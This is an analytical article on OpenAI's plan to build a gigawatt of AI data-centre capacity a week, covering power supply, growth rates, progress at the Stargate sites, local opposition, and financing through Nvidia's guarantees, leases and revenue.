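Grids need enough capacity for the few hours each year when demand is highest, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. A data centre that cuts its consumption at peak hours can use this idle capacity without requiring more to be built. Denning cites a Duke University estimate that this could free up 100 gigawatts in the United States if data centres cut back for a handful of hours a year. This is probably the cheapest power available to the industry, but at a gigawatt a week OpenAI alone would use it up in less than two years.

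Data centres can also run without the grid. Newkirk and colleagues modelled four ways of powering an AI data centre across the continental United States: a grid connection, a private gas plant, and two designs that combine solar panels with batteries. When they included the value of the computing a company loses while it waits for power, the better solar design was the cheapest in 85% of locations, although it rarely was on energy cost alone. The share fell to 55% when they assumed that gas plants would arrive faster than they do now.

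Waiting is expensive because the hardware costs far more than the electricity. If Abilene's $38 billion of hardware lasts five years, it costs about $7.6 billion a year, while a year's electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $0.7 billion. A company could pay double for electricity for all five years and still gain by starting six months earlier. The high price of hardware also weakens Denning's complaint that turbines for Altman's plan would cost $450 billion. Over 250 gigawatts, that is less than $2 billion per gigawatt, which is small compared with the price of the chips.

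The solar result depends on a model and covers individual sites, so it doesn't show that suppliers could deliver enough panels and batteries for 52 gigawatts a year. A solar panel in a sunny place produces perhaps a quarter of its rated power on average, so steady power on that scale would take more than 200 gigawatts of new panels every year. The United States added about 49 gigawatts of large-scale generating capacity of all kinds in 2024.

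China adds generating capacity at roughly the necessary rate. While lobbying Washington for faster construction, OpenAI (2025) put China's additions in 2024 at 429 gigawatts, or more than 8 a week. Most of this was solar and wind, so the average output was far lower, but a gigawatt of new data centres a week still looks possible for a large industrial economy. OpenAI could draw on several countries' grids by building abroad, but it could not easily use China's, the fastest-growing, because it doesn't offer its services there.

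### The pace of growth

OpenAI says it ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. To reach 250 gigawatts by the end of 2033, it would have to add an average of 31 gigawatts a year, well below the 52 a year that a gigawatt a week would add.

Going from 1.9 to 250 gigawatts in eight years means growing by about 84% a year, which is slower than OpenAI grew in 2024 and 2025, when its capacity tripled each year. But steady percentage growth would leave most of the construction to the final years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If it had 12 at the end of that year and then grew by the same percentage each year to reach 250 by the end of 2033, it would pass a gigawatt a week in 2032 and add almost 100 gigawatts in 2033 alone.

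OpenAI could triple its capacity partly because it was still a small customer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could grow by outbidding others for chips that manufacturers were making anyway. Adding 52 gigawatts a year would require suppliers to make far more chips. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading AI companies are using most of the world's supply, keeping up their recent growth would require the industry to more than double its spending every year. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

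A factory would also have to replace the equipment it had already built. If that equipment lasts five years, as Altman's price target assumes, a gigawatt a week can sustain at most about 260 gigawatts, because at that point all new hardware would go to replacing old hardware. Replacement would be easier than the original construction because the buildings and power supplies last longer, but OpenAI would still have to buy the chips again.

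### The factory and the robots

Altman's "factory" would be like repeating Abilene's construction without a pause. The campus has eight buildings of 103 megawatts each, so a gigawatt a week would mean finishing about ten such buildings every week. Epoch AI estimates that the first Abilene building took 16 months from land clearing to full operation. At that speed, builders would need to have nearly 700 buildings under construction at any time. Standard designs help because crews and suppliers can repeat the same work, and shorter construction times would reduce that number.

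Building a gigawatt a week would also require many workers. OpenAI estimated that 4.5 gigawatts would create more than 100,000 jobs, including temporary construction work and jobs at suppliers. At that ratio, the 52 gigawatts built in a year would create about 1.2 million. Data centres already compete for electricians, so it makes sense that Altman wants robots to do part of the work.

With the "self-replicating data centers" Altman described to Collison, robots would also make the chips and power equipment, and each new data centre would run more AI to control more robots. If this worked, the number of skilled workers and the caution of suppliers would no longer limit OpenAI's output, which could keep growing as long as the company had materials, land and permission to build.

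Approvals are the weak point, but in Constantin's account Altman's answer to Collison dealt only with parts. Robots could make more transformers and turbines, but they would not shorten a planning inquiry or a utility's review of a new connection. Replacing the remaining workers in chip plants would also save little time, because these plants are already among the most automated factories in the world and makers need years to bring a new one up to full production.

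OpenAI and its partners have shown at Abilene that they can repeat a standard building, and OpenAI has designed a chip. Altman told Collison that the company was also learning to build its own data centres. The robots are still only planned. In *Strengthening the US AI supply chain*, OpenAI asked American manufacturers for proposals to make data-centre parts and robotics. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI was hiring robotics engineers and that the robots would first help skilled workers build data centres and power grids. OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics project in 2021 to concentrate on language models.

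In mid-2026, Altman predicted that robots would have their "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙). That would be between mid-2028 and mid-2029, around when OpenAI would already have to be building at full speed to meet the 2033 target at a constant rate. Even on his forecast, then, people would have to build most of the factory before robots could help much.

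## What OpenAI has built and how it pays for it

OpenAI has announced far more computing capacity than it has running. Some of that gap is expected, because a large data centre takes years to build. But OpenAI and its partners have also quoted gigawatts for letters of intent, signed contracts and finished buildings alike. The same gigawatt can be counted twice, once when OpenAI announces a site and again when it announces the chips to fill it.

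### From pledges to contracts

Stargate began in January 2025 with a pledge of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts. In July, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts in a partnership worth more than $300 billion over five years. On the day of Altman's post, OpenAI (2025) added five sites, put Stargate's planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts, and said it expected to secure all 10 gigawatts by the end of the year.

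OpenAI was making agreements for chips at the same time. Nvidia's letter of intent covered at least 10 gigawatts. In October 2025, AMD agreed to supply another 6 gigawatts and gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as the two companies met certain milestones. A week later, OpenAI and the chip maker Broadcom announced 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design. The three agreements total 26 gigawatts, but some of these chips would go into the Stargate sites, so adding the chip and site totals would count some capacity twice.

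By the end of that month, Altman was saying OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts. In April 2026 the company had 10 gigawatts under contract and planned to have 30 by 2030, so much of the capacity he had called committed was apparently still only planned.

To grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030, OpenAI would have to add about 5.6 a year, or one every nine weeks. That is roughly a tenth of the pace Altman's weekly goal would require. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect the whole world to add about 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. OpenAI's planned yearly growth is still about a ninth of that, and a gigawatt a week would slightly exceed it.

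### What is on the ground

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026) reviewed the seven American sites and found work under way at all of them, but only Abilene in operation. The capacities below are for whole sites, so Abilene's figure is higher than its 824 megawatts of IT power.

| Site | Projected capacity | State in April 2026 | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Partly operating | Third quarter of 2026 |
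| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Roof going onto the first building | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Frame and roof of the first building | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations of the first building | End of 2028 |
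| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared | Unknown |

The seven sites total a little over 9 gigawatts, which is what Altman's goal would add in about nine weeks. Some are well behind OpenAI's original plans. In September 2025 it expected Lordstown to be operating in 2026, and thought Lordstown and Milam County could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. Seven months later, Epoch AI could see no large data centre under construction at Lordstown, which is mainly a factory for servers and data-centre equipment.

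Abilene has gone much better. Builders started clearing land at the end of May 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building was fully operational around 26 September 2025, three days after Altman's post. The second followed in December, the third and fourth in May 2026, and the fifth and sixth by September. Epoch AI thinks the last two were running by November, but Oracle had given no date for them, so it inferred this from how long an earlier building took. Such estimates can be wrong by months. The April review counted four buildings as operating, but a few days later Oracle said that 200 megawatts were in use, which is the capacity of only two buildings.

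If the November estimate is right, the campus reached full operation about 13 months after the post. Its capacity is about what Altman's goal would add in one week, slightly less if he meant IT power and slightly more if he meant power for the whole site. Between the first building and the last, Abilene added about 13 megawatts of IT power a week.

OpenAI's last known total operating capacity was 1.9 gigawatts, at the end of 2025. Abilene has added about 0.6 gigawatts of IT power since then, which would bring the total to roughly 2.5 if nothing else had changed. OpenAI also rents computing from Microsoft, CoreWeave and other cloud companies, so the true figure is probably higher.

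### Dropped projects, leases and a site of its own

OpenAI has also given up capacity it had planned to use. It was going to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused its British Stargate project because of regulatory hurdles and high energy costs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease Giant Ohio Data Center* (2026). It also pulled back from a project in Norway.

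OpenAI has changed course more than once on how much to build itself. At most Stargate sites, a developer puts up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it was designing and developing its own campus, Project Camellia, in Effingham County, Georgia. A month later it signed a 20-year lease on a much larger site in Ohio. Leasing spares OpenAI from raising the construction money itself but commits it to 20 years of rent. It may yet choose a similar arrangement in Georgia. *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) lists financing and the operating model among the things OpenAI still had to work out.

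The Effingham Herald put the cost of the Georgia campus at $20 billion, while *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) gave the higher figure in its headline. According to the technology site btw.media, the figures differ because the county expects at least $20 billion of investment, while OpenAI expects to spend more than $30 billion if it builds the whole campus. OpenAI did not announce a total cost, but said it was contracting for 3.2 gigawatts of power, which Georgia Power would deliver in phases between 2028 and 2032. At $30 billion, the campus would cost about $9 billion per gigawatt of site power, compared with about $26 billion at Abilene, so even the higher figure probably leaves out most of the chips.

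### Local opposition

Lordstown has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed the Michigan site. National polls also look bad for the industry. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. The Pew result may be more worrying for OpenAI, because it rose quickly and isn't limited to data centres near people's homes, where they often object to large construction projects.

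In July, New York's governor signed an order aimed at stopping large technology companies from building new data centres for a year. Chris Lehane told Axios that companies would get approvals only "if you're actually doing right by these communities" (*OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia*, 2026). In Georgia, OpenAI promised to pay for all the infrastructure the campus needs, to cut its power use before shortages affect households, and to publish an independent audit every year. It also offered $80 million in community benefits, less than 0.3% of the $30 billion it expects to spend, and up to $71 million in credits for Codex, its coding product. The promises about electricity are worth more to residents, because a utility that builds for a data centre may otherwise pass some of the cost to its other customers.

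Voters in the November 2026 elections rejected data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them (Gioino, *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI pledged to cover its own power bills and post financial guarantees. Sarah Friar said the company would continue to expand (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026).

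The votes will probably have little effect on what opens in 2027. Barkin and colleagues found that builders had already started on about three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the 20 leading states. Builders had not started on most of the capacity due in 2028, and the biggest risk to that capacity was a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas. OpenAI is exposed to that risk because it has two large Texas sites to finish by the end of 2028. Its Ohio and Georgia campuses are also due to get their first power that year.

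### The promised explanation of the financing

Altman had promised in the post to explain later in 2025 how OpenAI was paying for its plans. He came closest to doing so in November, when he was under pressure over remarks by Friar. She had used the word "backstop" at a Wall Street Journal event while suggesting that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. Critics took this as a request for taxpayers to cover OpenAI's losses. Friar withdrew the word within hours, and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout.

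Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said this was separate from the loan guarantees for American chip factories that OpenAI had discussed with the government. He expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year and reach hundreds of billions by 2030, and said the company could also borrow, sell more shares or sell computing capacity to other companies. He did not say how much each source would provide, and investors learned more from the individual deals.

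### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion

The first of these was supposed to be Nvidia's. Under the September 2025 letter of intent, OpenAI would receive up to $100 billion from Nvidia in stages as it deployed each gigawatt. But in December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the sum was "never a commitment" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026). Later that month, the companies replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

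OpenAI still intends to use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of its hardware through 2030 in an August 2026 post, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. That is more than the letter of intent had covered. By then, Nvidia had found another way to help pay for the buildings.

### The Ohio lease

The PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, will stand on private and federal land around a former uranium-enrichment plant. The plan includes 10 gigawatts of new generating capacity, which will support about 8 gigawatts of IT power (Nvidia, 2026). News reports used the generating figure when they called it a 10-gigawatt campus. At Altman's rate of a gigawatt per week, OpenAI would build the campus in eight weeks, or ten by the larger figure. The first 800 megawatts are scheduled for 2028, and construction is scheduled to continue through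 2032.

SB Energy, owned mostly by SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centre. It will also build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI will rent the site for 20 years and pay only for capacity that SB Energy has finished (OpenAI, 2026). Nvidia will supply the chips, with few exceptions allowed.

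SB Energy has to borrow heavily before it collects any rent, and its lenders need to believe that OpenAI will still be paying many years later. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, as The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* noted, so Nvidia guarantees part of OpenAI's payments. In its quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) set out guarantees of up to $105 billion on defined parts of the lease and power payments for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Each guarantee starts when SB Energy completes one of nine phases, and Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia may choose to cover the rest of the campus later.

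Nvidia has to pay if OpenAI misses its rent or defaults because it is insolvent. Nvidia could then become the tenant itself, have SB Energy look for a replacement, put the site up for sale or give up the lease. It could also delay the choice for up to a year if it covered some of the project's costs, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*. If a new tenant or buyer pays less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia makes up the difference. Deutscher, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that this also applies if OpenAI scraps the lease. But if OpenAI ends the lease in a way the contract allows, Nvidia's obligation also ends, so the guarantee mainly protects against OpenAI running out of money.

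The guarantee also ends once OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) therefore describes it as a substitute for the rating OpenAI lacks. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays, but State of AI considers that promise nearly worthless because Nvidia would be paying only if OpenAI could not. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI might miss a payment and recover, and even in a bankruptcy Nvidia would have a claim on its remaining assets.

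The guarantee covers land, power and buildings. OpenAI still has to find a way to pay for the chips. Nvidia expects the chips for the first 4.25 gigawatts to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion per generation of hardware installed.

### Suppliers paying their own customer

Nvidia's part in the Ohio deal revived the complaint that it funds demand for its own products. It is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which OpenAI also holds shares, and guaranteeing the rent of a tenant that will fill the site with Nvidia chips. Nvidia had considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion, and its shares fell about 4.5% in intraday trading when this became public in July, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026).

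Nvidia responded to the charge of circular financing by saying, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." But OpenAI has said it will pay with revenue and money raised from investors, and Nvidia is one of those investors. Nvidia could therefore fund some of the rent even if it never has to honour the guarantee.

Nvidia also argues that it could find another tenant, because so many companies use its chips. State of AI objects that the site would be hardest to rent out in the conditions that trigger the guarantee. How serious that objection is depends on why OpenAI failed. A rival that had taken its customers might want the 4 gigawatts in Ohio, but if customers had stopped paying for AI in general, hardly anyone would want the site at the old price.

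Nvidia could probably survive the loss. It earned about $64 billion in operating income in the quarter to July 2026, so the full $105 billion is less than five months' profit at that rate, though a slump in AI would cut those profits too. Lenders and smaller companies have less to fall back on. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. In the Ohio deal, it is at least fairly clear who would lose money, because Nvidia had to disclose the cap and the triggers. However, State of AI points out that Nvidia did not publish the guaranteed minimum values.

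### The changing total

OpenAI has given three different totals for its spending. In late 2025, Altman put the total at $1.4 trillion over roughly eight years for about 30 gigawatts. In early 2026, OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $600 billion for compute by 2030, and it later raised that figure to $750 billion.

The first total covers a longer period than the other two and, unlike them, includes the full cost of the capacity, whoever pays for it at first. A total for spending by 2030 leaves out whatever OpenAI will owe afterwards, which is a lot when it signs 20-year leases on buildings that open in 2028. The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI scaled back its plans. The two later figures seem comparable, and if they are, planned spending grew by a quarter.

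Thirty gigawatts at Abilene's price would cost about $1.1 trillion. To have that much by 2030 while spending $750 billion, OpenAI would need either much cheaper hardware or partners willing to pay up front and collect their money later, as in the Ohio lease.

### Revenue

OpenAI answers worries about its spending by arguing that computing capacity decides who wins the business. In April 2026 it titled a memo "Compute is the ballgame". Its sales supported that confidence for most of the year. By August its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) had passed $40 billion, roughly double the rate at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).

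In October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, rather than the roughly $70 billion given in earlier reports. OpenAI then expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Annualized revenue would have to grow by 40% in December to meet the target.

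Revenue was flat for only two months and had still more than doubled in a year. But if OpenAI spends $750 billion on compute between 2026 and 2030, it will pay an average of $150 billion a year, three times its current revenue. It can cover some of the difference by selling shares. At the $852 billion valuation that State of AI cites, selling a tenth of the company would raise about $85 billion, less than seven months of that spending.
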